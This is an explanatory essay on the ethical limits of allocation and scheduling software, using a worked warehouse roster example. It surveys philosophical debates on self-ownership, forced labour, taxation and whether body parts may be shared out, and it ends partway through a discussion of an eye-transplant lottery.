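# Limits on what AI allocation systems may manage: people's minds, bodies and labour

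## What does it mean for a system to allocate people rather than things?

An allocation system is software that decides, or largely decides, who gets what or who does what when goods or workers are scarce. Such software can rank patients for donated organs, match homeless people with housing or place refugee families in towns. Employers use it to assign shifts, tasks and pay, a practice called algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers). Some writers imagine one system planning a whole economy. People, unlike things, have views about where they go. The dispute over allocation systems is about how that difference should affect which goods the software may distribute and whether it must leave each person's body, mind and work under that person's control.

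It isn't always clear whether software "decides" an allocation. The cross-disciplinary review *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (2023) covers algorithms that give resources directly to individuals and excludes those that only make predictions to help officials set priorities. That distinction is convenient for a literature search but harder to apply in an office, where a caseworker who follows a predicted score nearly every time has handed most of the decision to the software. The definition above therefore includes software that "largely decides". Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, narrows the field differently, to scarce resources that society controls and has chosen not to sell. He lists four questions for designers of such systems: what counts as a good outcome, how each person would fare under each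 possible allocation, how to find the best allocation within the limits that fairness sets, and what incentives the system creates. Most jobs fall outside his setting because people sell their labour, but all four questions apply to a staff roster.

### Objective functions and constraints

The objective function is the quantity that an optimising system's designers build it to maximise. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable answer has to meet. Suppose a warehouse has three workers and three jobs, and the manager knows how many pallets each worker would move in each job.

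| | Day | Night | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The constraints are that each worker does exactly one job and each job gets exactly one worker, and the objective is to maximize total output. Let $v_{ij}$ be worker $i$'s output at job $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if worker $i$ does job $j$ and 0 otherwise. The software picks the $x_{ij}$ that make $\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}x_{ij}$ largest, provided the $x_{ij}$ add up to 1 for every worker and for every job. Only six rosters meet the constraints.

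| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Day | Heavy | 24 |
| Night | Heavy | Day | 20 |
| Day | Night | Heavy | 19 |
| Day | Heavy | Night | 16 |
| Heavy | Day | Night | 15 |
| Heavy | Night | Day | 14 |

The best total is 24, with Ana on nights. This can be worked out by hand, but the number of possible rosters grows very fast as nurses and days are added. The smaller cases in OptaPlanner's *Nurse rostering (INRC 2010)*, a worked example for a scheduling program, have only ten nurses and four weeks, but about 10^152 possible rosters.

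The arithmetic doesn't show that output is the right thing to add up. Das takes from the political theorist Jon Elster three rules that institutions have used to share out scarce goods. Transplant lists often put the sickest first, selective schools take the pupils who will end up strongest, and battlefield medics treat whoever will gain most from treatment. Three patients might need the same hospital bed, which would raise the first patient's welfare from 1 to 3, the second's from 4 to 8 and the third's from 8 to 9. The sickest-first rule gives the bed to the first patient, the greatest-gain rule to the second and the best-result rule to the third. An optimiser can carry out any of these rules, but someone has to choose the rule first.

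### Giving goods, placing people, changing people

When a system allocates goods, people are the recipients. Das notes that work on these problems usually assumes that people would prefer some allocation to none. On that assumption, refusal matters little, because someone who does not want a flat can turn it down and the next household on the list moves in.

Assigning people to tasks or places is different from giving things to people, though the two can look the same on paper. Draft boards assign people, so Elster's subject includes what he calls "necessary burdens" as well as goods. Refugee resettlement does both, because a family receives a place to live and an authority sends it there. *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (2022) starts from a set of families, a set of locations and a prediction of how well each family would integrate in each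 location. It calls a matching "government-optimal" if it has the highest total predicted success, regardless of how the families would rank the locations. It also defines matchings that reach at least a chosen fraction of that top score, which leaves some room for the families' preferences.

The formal problem does not distinguish allocating people from allocating things. If the warehouse table is turned on its side, with jobs down the left and workers along the top, the best total is still 24, so assigning shifts to workers gives the same result as assigning workers to shifts. Ana's figures could equally describe a forklift truck, and the optimiser would treat them identically. The difference lies outside the table. A food parcel can go to a household without anyone going with it, but a night of Ana's work requires Ana to be awake and in the warehouse at three in the morning. The economist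 Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, based his account of who earns what on the fact that free people do not come to their work as a machine, a horse or a slave does. If they did, he thought, each would earn just enough to cover the cost of their production and their wear and tear.

A system can also change the people themselves. Choosing a roster takes the table as given, but a manager, or a program acting for one, can change the table by training Ben until his night output rises from 5 to 8, monitoring Ana so closely that she works faster, or wearing down her dislike of nights. A managed input is a feature of a person, such as effort or wishes, that a system treats as adjustable in this way. Changing what a person wants is called preference shaping, whether it is intended or a side effect of optimisation. Most people would see nothing wrong with training Ben if he asked for it. The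 hard cases are those in which the change raises the total and the person had no say in it, or did not notice.

### Five strengths of direction

How hard a system pushes is a separate matter from which operation it performs. The same night shift can reach Ana in five ways.

| Strength | What the system does | What happens if Ana says no |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows her that the night job is open and what it involves | There is nothing yet to refuse |
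| Recommending | Puts nights at the top of her list of options | She picks another job and loses nothing |
| Pricing | Attaches a bonus to nights, or a pay cut to days | She may still choose days, and goes without the money |
| Assigning | Enters her on the roster for nights | She has to ask for a change or fail to turn up |
| Enforcing | Backs the roster with a lockout, a suspension or dismissal | She loses access to work, or cannot in practice do otherwise |

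The boundaries are not sharp, since a large enough pay cut for choosing day shifts works much like a sanction. The last column is a better guide to a real system than the wording on the screen, which may mislead. For example, an app that "suggests" a night shift and then sends fewer offers to anyone who declines is using pricing.

Systems assign people without enforcing the assignment more often than one might expect. In a United States resettlement programme studied in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019), placement officers centrally assigned refugees to one of about 40 locations but did not decide whether they stayed there. The paper uses records of whether each refugee had moved away within 90 days to infer which locations refugees preferred.

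Public health ethics has a similar scale. The "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) ranks government policies by how far they intrude on private choices, and requires a stronger justification for each higher rung. In the wording reproduced by Hampshire County Council, eliminating choice, as with compulsory isolation, ranks above restricting it, as when a government removes unhealthy ingredients from food. Disincentives such as cigarette taxes rank below both. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that a ladder of this kind assumes people are most autonomous when left alone, and proposes a two-sided version on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it.

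The objection also applies to the warehouse. If Ana has never seen the night rates, showing them to her gives her more control over her working life than a manager's silence would. A firm rule can protect her too, for instance by capping the number of nights anybody may work in a week. So the five strengths rank how hard it is to say no, not how much freedom a person ends up with.

A mild push can also have a large effect on a person. Enforcing a roster leaves Ana's opinion of night work unchanged. A long run of well-chosen messages might change that opinion, even if each one only informs or recommends, and this would affect her more deeply than the roster did.

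### What Ana's refusal costs

Suppose Ana dislikes working nights. A programmer can write this into the software as a hard constraint, which every acceptable roster must satisfy, or as a soft constraint, which lowers the score of any roster that breaks it.

The hard version lets Ana refuse nights, which rules out the two rosters worth 24 and 20 pallets. The best of the remaining four is worth 19, with Ana on days, Ben on nights and Chloe on heavy work. Ana's refusal therefore lowers the best total by 5 pallets. Three of these are lost because Ana moves 6 pallets on days instead of 9 on nights, and the other two because Ben moves 5 on nights instead of 7 on days. Ben may not like nights either, and if he can also refuse them, the best total drops to 16, with Chloe on nights. If all three can refuse, no roster meets the constraints, and the manager would have to leave the job empty, hire someone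 or make nights more attractive.

In the soft version, the software subtracts a penalty $p$ from the score of any roster that puts Ana on nights. The best such roster scores $24 - p$, and the best roster that keeps her off nights scores 19. With a penalty of 3, the scores are 21 and 19, so the optimiser puts her on nights despite her dislike. With a penalty of 6, they are 18 and 19, and she gets the day shift. The outcome switches at a penalty of 5, which is how much the best score would fall if she refused nights.

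A penalty of 6 and a right to refuse produce the same roster at the current figures, but they can produce different rosters when the figures change. Suppose new equipment raises Ana's night output from 9 to 11. Under the penalty, the night roster now scores 26 less 6, or 20, which is more than the day roster's 19, so the system puts Ana back on nights although she dislikes them exactly as much as before. With a right to refuse, she would stay on days, and the output lost by keeping her there would rise from 5 to 7.

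Published examples of scheduling software mostly treat what workers want as a soft constraint. In OptaPlanner's example, the hard constraints are that somebody fills every shift and that nobody works two shifts in a day. An employee's request not to work a certain shift is soft. The limits in the employee's contract are also soft, and the stated reason is that "the business frequently violates these". Google's *Employee Scheduling* guide likewise requires coverage but only tries to satisfy nurses' requests as far as possible. Google's sample code for a similar problem gives a weight of 4 to one employee's wish to avoid a particular Friday night. It applies the same penalty of 4 whenever somebody works an afternoon shift one day and a night shift the next, and a penalty of 5 for each surplus worker on a night shift. It forbids a morning shift straight after a night shift, so the tools can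 also express a veto. These are teaching examples, not evidence of what any particular employer runs, but they show that whether a request is treated as a wish or a veto can depend on how somebody chose to write a few lines of code.

Matching theory has a formal property similar to the veto. Economists call an outcome individually rational when nobody gets something they rank below their outside option, which is what they would have if they stayed out. *Priority Blockers* (2026), which applies matching theory to refugee families, secures this property by assigning only admissible pairs of family and locality, under a stated convention about the outside option. How much the property protects someone depends on what that option is. It protects Ana if her alternative to nights is the day shift, but if her alternative is losing her income, a roster could satisfy it and still leave her with very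 little choice.

Another difficulty with the soft version is that someone has to decide how many pallets Ana's dislike is worth. If Ana reports the figure herself and knows how the software uses it, she has good reason to report 6 when the true figure is 3. If the manager sets it, the manager can put her on nights by choosing 4.

Whether an exchange rate is appropriate depends on who has the right to decide if Ana works the night shift. If the employer does, her dislike is useful information, and the size of the penalty is a matter of considerate management. If Ana does, the decision belongs to her protected sphere, the set of choices about a person that only that person may make, and the 5 lost pallets do not entitle anyone to override her. Ben also has a stake in this, since he works the night when she declines.

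Suppose Ana can choose whether to work nights. Her consent is still worth 5 pallets to the warehouse, so a system built to raise output will score better the more often she agrees. In the soft version, cutting her dislike from 6 to 3 lifts the best score from 19 to 21, and removing it altogether lifts the score to 24. The software might show her accurately what nights pay, or offer her a bonus worth up to 5 pallets. It might also give her the worst of the day work until nights look better, or test messages on her until one wears down her reluctance. Ana keeps her formal right to refuse in all of these cases, but that right doesn't settle in which of them her answer is still her own.

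## Do people own their bodies and their labour?

On one view, Ana decides about her nights because she belongs to herself. Self-ownership is the claim that each person has the same rights over themselves as an owner has over a thing, including the rights to exclude others and to transfer it. If this is true, losing 5 pallets because Ana refused gives the warehouse no more right to her night than needing a car gives a neighbour a right to hers. Modern philosophers have argued about self-ownership mostly in disputes over taxation. Self-ownership protects Ana from some kinds of direction much better than from others.

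### The rights in the bundle

Ownership is usually best thought of as a bundle of separate rights. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the most influential modern defence of a state that only protects people's rights. In it, he argues that the central right in the bundle is the right to choose what happens to an object, from among the things that are permitted. For example, the owner of a knife may decide where to keep it, but may not stab someone with it. Different people can hold different rights over the same object. Neighbours might buy the right to choose the outside colour of a house, while the person living there decides what happens indoors.

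Four of these rights matter most when the thing owned is a person. Ana has a right of use if she may decide what to do with her body and her time, and a right of exclusion if others need her permission to touch her or put her to work. A right of transfer lets her lend, sell or give away these rights. An immunity from taking means nobody can take these rights from her without her consent, however much good taking them would do. People who appeal to self-ownership rely on different rights in the bundle, and some of their claims need an extra premise.

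| Claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Nobody may operate on Ana without her permission | Exclusion and immunity |
| Nobody may draft Ana onto the night shift | Use, exclusion and immunity |
| Ana may sign away her say over shifts for ten years | Transfer |
| Ana may sell herself as a slave | Transfer of the whole bundle, for good |
| Nobody may tax Ana's wages | Transfer and immunity, plus a right to keep everything the buyer pays |
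| Ana comes to own the land she clears | Ownership of her labour, plus a rule that extends it to things |

Full self-ownership includes all four rights at full strength. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the leading critique of the idea from the left, Cohen (1986) explains that a self-owner has the same rights over himself that a slaveholder has over a slave. On his account, "self" means only that the owner and the thing owned are the same whole person, so Ana can claim her arm without showing that it is an essential part of her innermost self. Cohen adds in the second part of the essay that, under full self-ownership, other people may force a self-owner not to harm them but may never force her to help.

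### Locke's smaller claim

The usual starting point is the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who wrote in chapter V of the *Second Treatise of Government* that every man has "a property in his own person", to which nobody else has any right. Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own a field or a deer if God had given the earth to everybody in common. He argued that a person owns his labour and comes to own an unowned thing by mixing his labour with it. He also assumed that labour could change hands, since he counted turf cut by a servant as the master's property.

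Locke gave people less than full self-ownership. He thought God owned human beings because God had made them, so their lives were not theirs to dispose of. He therefore concluded, in his chapter on slavery, that nobody can enslave himself by agreement, because a man can't hand over a power over his life that he does not have. People could sell themselves into what he called drudgery, in which the master had no right to kill them. As Nozick notes, Locke also gave anyone in extreme want, with no other means of living, a title to part of another person's surplus. Locke's self-owner therefore has strong rights of use and exclusion, a limited right of transfer and an incomplete immunity. Later writers who dropped the theology had to decide whether to keep the limits that rested on it.

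### Taxing earnings and forced labour

Nozick dropped most of them. He uses the word "self-ownership" only once in the book, in a passage on whether the state may tax earnings to help the needy. There he claims that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". His argument goes roughly like this.

1. To have a property right in something is to have the right to decide what happens to it. In this sense people have a property in themselves, since each has the right to decide what to do and to reap the benefits of doing it.
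2. Taking the earnings from some number of hours' work is like taking those hours from the worker and making her spend them on someone else's purposes.
3. People who may take her hours in this way, by right, make part of the decision about what she does and what her work is for.
4. A right to make such decisions about an animal or an object would be a property right in it.
5. So principles of justice that entitle everyone to a share of the total product make other people part-owners of her.

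If a state takes a quarter of Ana's wages, then by step 2 ten hours of her forty-hour week belong to other people. One could reply that the state hasn't told her to do anything. She can stack shelves, sing in a band or work less. Nozick answers with a series of forced-labour schemes. The first specifies one activity, the second offers a choice of two, and so on. He doubts that adding options ever turns forced labour into something else. That seems too quick, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Ana has occupational freedom (the freedom to choose one's work and to refuse or leave it) and a conscript does not, even if both lose the product of ten hours' work.

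Another reply is that Ana could avoid the tax by earning only enough for her basic needs. Nozick says she is still forced, because other people have used the threat of force to limit her to two options, paying the tax or living at bare subsistence. He also asks why the tax should fall on her if it spares people who choose leisure. Suppose one man likes films and has to earn money for a ticket, while another likes sunsets, which are free. If it would be wrong to seize the second man's evening to help the needy, Nozick sees no reason why it would be right to seize the first man's ticket money. This challenges anyone who thinks that effort alone creates a duty to contribute. It has less force against someone who taxes earnings because, unlike spare evenings, they can be measured, a possibility Nozick mentions.

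In a footnote, Nozick says he doesn't know whether his arguments prove that such taxation is forced labour or only that the two are similar enough for the comparison to be illuminating. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, an article sympathetic to him, points out that he allows whatever taxation the minimal state (one that only protects people's rights) needs to pay for itself. It adds that his arguments, applied consistently, might rule that out too. If taking ten hours' wages to fund hospitals is forced labour, it is hard to see why taking ten hours' wages to fund police is not. Moore (2021), in a paper of the same title, defends the comparison through a series of cases. According to Salsman in *The Independent Review*, Nozick later amended his view and endorsed taxes on inheritance, though these take nothing the heir has worked for.

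Ana can have full control over her body, and a right to refuse any job, without having a right to the whole price that a buyer would pay for her work. That price depends on how many other people can drive a forklift and how many warehouses need a driver. In *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, Vallentyne agrees that full ownership of a resource is incompatible with just taxation of its use, but finds that several forms of nearly full ownership are compatible with it. So someone can consistently think that Ana may refuse night shifts and that her earnings from day shifts may be taxed.

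### Everyone owns everyone

Nozick makes one of his arguments about self-ownership through a story in which some people sell shares in themselves to raise money. Each divides his rights over himself into a long list, which includes the right to decide what occupation he will try, whom he will marry among those willing, where he will live and what he will read. He keeps some of these rights and sells the rest. Buyers soon look for rights with practical uses, such as the right to decide whether someone will take drugs, what share of his income will go to various purposes, whether he will fight in a war, and whether others may take parts of his body for transplant.

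At first, one owner or a small group ends up holding nearly all the shares that some people have sold in themselves. Those people live under domination, meaning that others can interfere with them at will, whether or not they do. Nozick accepts that their condition is oppressive but holds that it is not unjust, because it arose through voluntary exchanges from a starting point that was not unjust. Later sellers protect themselves by limiting how many shares one buyer may hold. This spreads ownership but makes it inefficient, because shareholders have to hold separate meetings about a man's hairstyle and his lifestyle, and some people do little but attend meetings. To fix this, people trade shares at a great convention for three days, until each person owns exactly one share in every right over every person, including himself.

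The participants think of this as an even trade, and arithmetically it is. In a society of 100 people, each gives up full ownership of one person and receives a hundredth share in each of 100 people. But each has gone from making all the decisions about his own life to having one vote in a hundred on those decisions and on everybody else's. Nozick calls the result demoktesis, "ownership of the people, by the people, and for the people", and says it is recognisably a modern democratic state.

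The founders of this society sold their shares freely, so by the rules of the story they have no complaint. Their children are a harder case because they have sold nothing, and some of them refuse to sign. The others tell them that they may leave, although no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months, but that they may not buy land nearby and live on it outside the system. People in real states are in a similar position, since hardly anyone there has signed anything either. Nozick himself holds that an imaginary history that depends on each person's consent can't make actual institutions just if some actual person would not consent.

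A companion piece, the Tale of the Slave, covers the same ground in nine steps. A brutal master becomes kinder. He begins to allocate things among his slaves fairly, according to their needs and merit. He then requires only three days' work a week, and later lets them work where they like and send him three-sevenths of their wages. Next he hands his powers to 10,000 of his slaves to exercise jointly, and they eventually let the one remaining slave vote with them. Nozick asks which step stopped it from being the tale of a slave. Readers who think the third master's fair allocation is better than the first master's beatings, but still slavery, have accepted much of his argument, because they agree that the quality of an allocation doesn't settle whether anyone was entitled to make it.

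A democrat can answer that the 10,000 keep vast powers throughout the tale, with no decisions placed off limits. Nozick also remarks, in the story of the shares, that spreading ownership changes who holds power over a person without reducing the amount of power. Many democrats would agree, and would say this is why constitutions put certain choices beyond the reach of a vote. If so, the way out of the slave's condition is a protected sphere of personal choices, which might be much smaller than full self-ownership.

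### Conscription and the harsh contract

Ana might lose her say over night work in two ways. In the first, an authority that allocates labour for the whole city puts her on the warehouse roster without asking. Full self-ownership forbids this however large the gain in output, because it treats her rights as side constraints, limits that may not be broken even when breaking them would do more good. In the second, she has run out of savings, and the only employer in town offers her a ten-year contract under which she works whatever shifts he chooses and pays a heavy penalty if she leaves. Full self-ownership permits this because it gives her the right to transfer control over her working time, which she would exercise by signing.

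Nothing in this reasoning rules out voluntary slavery. Nozick believes that a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. The same system would let a person bind himself permanently never to make such a sale, but it would not let anyone make the choice for someone else. In terms of the warehouse roster, Ana holds a hard constraint that only she can delete, and she may accept money for deleting it. An inalienable right, which she could not sell, would protect her from such a contract, but it would also make her less of an owner, because owners can sell what they own.

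Nozick can call the ten-year contract free even though Ana's alternative was hunger. On his view, having few choices does not make an action forced unless somebody narrowed those choices by violating a right. He thinks tax collectors do this to Ana by threatening her with force, but the employer does not if her savings ran out through bad luck and nobody wronged her.

The account also exposes a weak point in the case against taxation. The tax counts as force only if collecting it violates Ana's rights, and it violates her rights only if she was already entitled to her whole wage, which is what the two sides disagree about. Cohen makes a related complaint in *Nozick on Appropriation*, that Nozick gives no independent account of freedom from which self-ownership could be derived. Cohen therefore thinks it misleading to call Nozick's book a philosophy of liberty, since he sees its primary commitment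 as self-ownership. In the case of the ten-year contract, someone who cared most about liberty would be troubled that Ana had so little of it left, while someone who cared most about ownership would ask only whether the sale was valid.

Nozick's defenders can narrow his claim to make it easier to accept. Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, reads him as talking only about the duties that others may enforce, which are a small part of morality. Then Ana's employer may be behaving very badly, and her neighbours may have good reason to shame him or to pay her rent, but they may not cancel the contract by force. This reading makes Nozick's position more coherent, but Ana still has to work nights.

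### Owning oneself without owning the world

Ana has to sign because other people own the town's warehouses, houses and land. Self-ownership doesn't by itself explain how they came to own them. Nozick mocks Locke's idea that people acquire things by mixing their labour with them. He asks whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or only waste his juice. He gives more weight to Locke's proviso that whoever takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others. Read strictly, the proviso seems to rule out all property. The last person to take land leaves the next with none, so that taking is not allowed. But then the person before him left nobody else able to take land permissibly, so his taking was not allowed either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier taking. To avoid this, Nozick suggests a weaker version, under which others may lose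 the chance to acquire land of their own so long as losing the free use of it does not leave them worse off.

Cohen objects that this test makes too narrow a comparison. Suppose A and B both graze animals on common land until A fences it off and hires B for slightly more than B used to make. B is no worse off than before, so A's claim to the land passes the test. But the test ignores the possibility that B might have fenced the land first and run it better, or that the two might have agreed to run it together. Comparing incomes also leaves out the fact that B now takes orders from A.

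Cohen argues more generally that accepting self-ownership doesn't commit a person to any particular view about who owns the world. Nozick assumes that the world begins unowned. Cohen instead imagines a world that belongs to everyone jointly, so that nobody may use any of it without everyone's agreement. Two people live there: Able, who can grow food, and Infirm, who can't. Each owns himself completely, and nobody may force Able to feed Infirm. But Able can't plant anything without Infirm's agreement, so Infirm can bargain for a share of the crop, and Able's talent no longer guarantees him the larger share. The large inequalities that Nozick defends therefore depend on his assumption that the world begins unowned, as well as on self-ownership.

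Libertarians reply that Able's self-ownership is worthless if he needs permission to dig a hole. Cohen accepts this but points out that a worker with no property can't do anything either without the agreement of someone who owns land or tools, so either both have real self-ownership or neither does. A libertarian might say that the cases differ because a worker can approach many owners while Able has only one partner to deal with, but that difference largely disappears in a town with one employer. Cohen needed to show only that self-ownership leaves open whether the world begins in joint ownership. The claim that it does would need its own defence.

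### Self-ownership with equal shares

Left-libertarians try to keep self-ownership and achieve equality through the division of the world's resources. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003), gives each person very stringent rights to control their mind and body and to keep all the income they can gain from them through untaxed exchange. But he revises Locke's proviso so that people may take unowned resources only if they leave everyone else able to take an equally advantageous share. He measures advantage by the opportunity to live well, so someone with fewer abilities is entitled to more land.

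He illustrates this with an island on which some people can farm and others, because of disabilities, cannot. The able-bodied get the farmland inland, and the disabled get the whole seafront. The able-bodied want to go to the beach, so they give the disabled food in exchange for access. Everyone does about equally well, and nobody is forced to work for anyone else. The example depends on the farmers liking the sea and on the island having enough valuable land to make up for large differences in ability. A country where most income comes from skill might not have enough.

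The island also suggests an answer to the ten-year contract. Otsuka calls self-ownership robust when a person has both the right itself and enough worldly resources that necessity will not force her to work for others. With an equal share of the town's land, Ana could turn the employer down. She might still sign for the money, because her right of transfer is as broad as it was in Nozick, but she would not need the contract to feed herself.

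Peter Vallentyne, another left-libertarian, likewise directs taxation at natural resources rather than at people. If two farmers work equally hard and well, but one gets ten sacks of grain from good soil and the other gets six from poor soil, a tax of four sacks on the first takes only the difference due to the soil. A farmer who gets ten sacks from poor soil by working longer owes nothing. Real incomes are rarely so easy to divide. A programmer's salary depends on her talent, on the land under the office, and on the schools and laws that let her work there. Barbara Fried argued in 2004 that the idea of self-ownership is too indefinite to separate these contributions. Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Otsuka replied the following year that the idea has a definite core, though they acknowledged some indeterminacy around it.

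### Smoke and small risks

If exclusion means that nobody may affect Ana's body without her permission, then a neighbour who lights a fire violates her rights when a few particles of smoke reach her lungs. So does anyone who drives past her house, since there is a small chance that the car will hit her. The neighbour could not realistically get everyone's permission first. Even if each of 10,000 people downwind had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 22,000.

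David Sobel argues in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012) that libertarians will have to say self-ownership protects people less strongly against trivial intrusions than against serious ones, especially where the intrusion lets other people get on with their lives. But once the size of the harm and the benefit to others count here, it is hard to keep them from counting in other cases. A small tax on a rich man may do him little harm and save somebody's life. If smoke is permissible because it barely harms Ana and lets her neighbours cook, the libertarian needs a new reason to forbid the tax.

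One reply is to distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. Vallentyne says that people infringe a right when they cross, without suitable authorisation, the boundary it protects, so some crossings may be justified. This handles the smoke example, but it seems to concede Sobel's point about the tax. Another reply is to require compensation. Nozick himself says that people who prohibit others' risky activities for their own safety must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages, so he already treated risk as something for the parties to settle by payment rather than by an absolute veto.

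Otsuka's version avoids part of the difficulty because the right forbids only intentionally using a person by forcing her to sacrifice life, limb or labour. A driver who happens to put Ana at risk is not using her. This seems to be the most promising reply, and it matters for work as well as smoke, because an authority that drafts Ana onto night shifts does use her. However, a tax collector need not want her labour in particular, and would accept the same money from a lottery win. A right against being used may therefore protect her much more strongly from conscription than from taxation.

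### Is ownership the reason?

Sobel's libertarian keeps adjusting what self-ownership includes so that it forbids slavery and allows bonfires. Tadros (2020), in *Ownership and the Moral Significance of the Self*, claims that self-ownership plays no role in justifying conclusions in moral and political philosophy, whether or not people own themselves. He thinks the libertarian's argument runs backwards, because self-ownership is better understood as a conclusion of such arguments than as their source.

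Suppose Ana says that a surgeon may not operate on her without permission because she owns her body. If owning her body means having a bundle of rights (use, exclusion, transfer and immunity), then she is saying that the surgeon needs her permission because she has a right to be asked for it, along with other rights that have nothing to do with surgery. She still needs a reason why she has the right to exclude, and the other rights in the bundle don't supply one.

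A defender of self-ownership might answer that it gives a single reason why assault, slavery, conscription and the taking of organs all seem wrong. But the same reason would permit Ana to sell herself and forbid her neighbours to tax her, and many people who condemn slavery reject those conclusions. They could be mistaken, but saying that people own themselves is not enough to show it.

Tadros suggests instead that the self is morally significant, an idea he says he is only beginning to explore. Cohen's definition treated the "self" in "self-ownership" as merely reflexive, as in "self-service", whereas Tadros looks for the explanation in what a self is. This leads him to the debate about what makes someone the same person over time. He is sympathetic to the view that physical continuity matters, and doubts that only the brain's continuity does. If the body matters because of its connection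 with the self, Ana's claim to refuse the surgeon looks very strong. Her claim to refuse the night shift may be strong too, since the work would occupy her whole self. She would need a different argument to claim the last pound of her wages or the power to sell herself.

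## Which goods may be shared out, and are bodies among them?

Ana's claim to refuse a surgeon looks much stronger than her claim to keep the last pound of her wages, whether or not she owns herself. An allocation system that respects this difference needs a test for which goods belong in a common pool, meaning goods that an allocator may share out by rule even if their current holders object. Michael Walzer, Margaret Jane Radin and Ronald Dworkin developed the best-known tests in the 1980s, writing about markets and welfare states rather than software.

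### Walzer: each good has its own rule

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that no single rule is right for distributing everything. He thinks the people in a society give each good a meaning, which determines how it should be distributed. Medical care should go to the ill because they are ill, and honours to people who have earned them. In his view, injustice arises when people can use their success with one good to gain control of others. During the American Civil War, for example, a drafted man could pay 300 dollars to stay at home, so whether he had to risk his life depended on his money. Walzer wants societies to block such exchanges, along with the sale of human beings.

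An allocator that followed Walzer could handle a wide range of goods, provided it used the right rule for each. A hospital's software could rank patients by how ill they were but could not use their credit scores. This rules out using a single objective function to allocate livers, flats and night shifts, because it would let a person's usefulness in the warehouse affect her place in the queue for surgery.

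The test fails when people disagree about what a good means. Dworkin made this complaint in a review of the book, using the example of medicine. He argued that Americans have no shared meaning to consult because they disagree about how far care should depend on money. Even people who agree that organs are for the sick may disagree about whether to prioritise the sickest patient or the one with the most to gain.

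A more serious problem with Walzer's test is that it protects people's bodies only as long as a society understands them in a certain way. People in Britain mostly see an organ as something a person may give, so the test keeps living people's kidneys out of the pool. If everyone came to see spare kidneys as common stock, Walzer would have little basis for objecting beyond whatever minimum of decency he thinks all societies share.

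### Radin: things bound up with the person

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguishes property by how closely it is tied to its holder. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), she notes that insurance money can compensate a jeweller for a stolen ring, but not someone whose beloved wedding ring is stolen. She calls property like the jeweller's ring fungible and property like the wedding ring personal. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), she argues that people should be able to give some things away but not sell them, because putting a price on them encourages a degraded idea of what a person is.

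Under this test, an allocator may trade and price fungible goods freely. It may also pass on certain personal goods that people have given, but may not offer money for them. The body is about as personal as anything can be, though Radin allows that parts of it can become fungible once removed, as when a wigmaker buys cut hair.

Radin wrote mainly about markets, so her argument doesn't directly cover a state that seizes kidneys without buying or selling them. Her test can be extended to cover this, since if it is worse to take a wedding ring than its cash value, it should be worse still to take a kidney. But the protection would then depend on how attached people are to their kidneys, and many people never think about theirs but would be heartbroken to lose their house. Radin also recognised that banning a sale can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because someone desperate enough to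 sell a kidney remains just as poor if she isn't allowed to.

### Dworkin: a line around the body

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin needed a firmer barrier around the body because his own theory treated so much as shareable. Cohen describes him and John Rawls as treating people's talents as a matter of luck and therefore, with important qualifications, as resources for society to deal with. Having two good eyes is a matter of luck too, so the same reasoning could also apply to eyes. In a 1983 essay, Dworkin proposed "a prophylactic line that comes close to making the body inviolate" (quoted in Eyal (2009), *Is the Body Special?*). Body parts inside this line do not count as social resources.

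A prophylactic rule forbids some harmless acts to guard against harmful ones. A rule of this kind for bodies would let an allocator tax the sighted to pay for guide dogs, but not take their eyes. A programmer could write it as a hard constraint without estimating how much anyone would mind losing an eye.

It is less clear why sharing should stop at the boundary of the body. According to Fabre (2003), in *Justice and the Compulsory Taking of Live Body Parts*, Dworkin draws on Kant's idea that the whole body makes up the person, so that someone who loses parts of it is no longer a person. But it is very hard to believe that a woman who has given her brother a kidney and gone back to work is no longer a person.

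A system could also get around this line without compelling anyone to have surgery. In *Income Redistribution, Body-Part Redistribution, and Respect for the Separateness of Persons*, Mazor (2019) imagines a Two-Kidney Tax that takes all the labour income of anyone with two healthy kidneys. Surgery still requires consent, but many people give it to keep their income. In the terms used for Ana's night shift, the state has moved from enforcing to pricing. An optimiser built to increase transplants could arrive at the same policy if it were forbidden to compel surgery but allowed to adjust tax rates. So a rule that protects bodies must also cover what a system may do to a person's income and housing to gain access to her body.

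The line protects too much in another of Mazor's cases. A pandemic will kill a billion people unless doctors can study one drop of blood from its only survivor, who refuses. Mazor thinks the doctors may take the blood anyway, a view that is hard to reject. Dworkin's phrase "comes close to" allows for an exception but leaves its size and grounds unspecified.

### A lottery for eyes

Writers on self-ownership often discuss a forced transfer of eyes from the sighted to the blind. Nozick raises it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in his chapter on distributive justice. Freiman and Lerner explain in *Self-Ownership and Disgust* (2015) that he complains Rawls has no principled objection to moving eyeballs if that would do most for the worst off. Cohen introduces a lottery version in the first part of his 1986 essay on self-ownership. He supposes that eye transplants have become easy and that the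 state makes potential donors draw lots. Each loser gives up one eye to somebody who would otherwise be blind.

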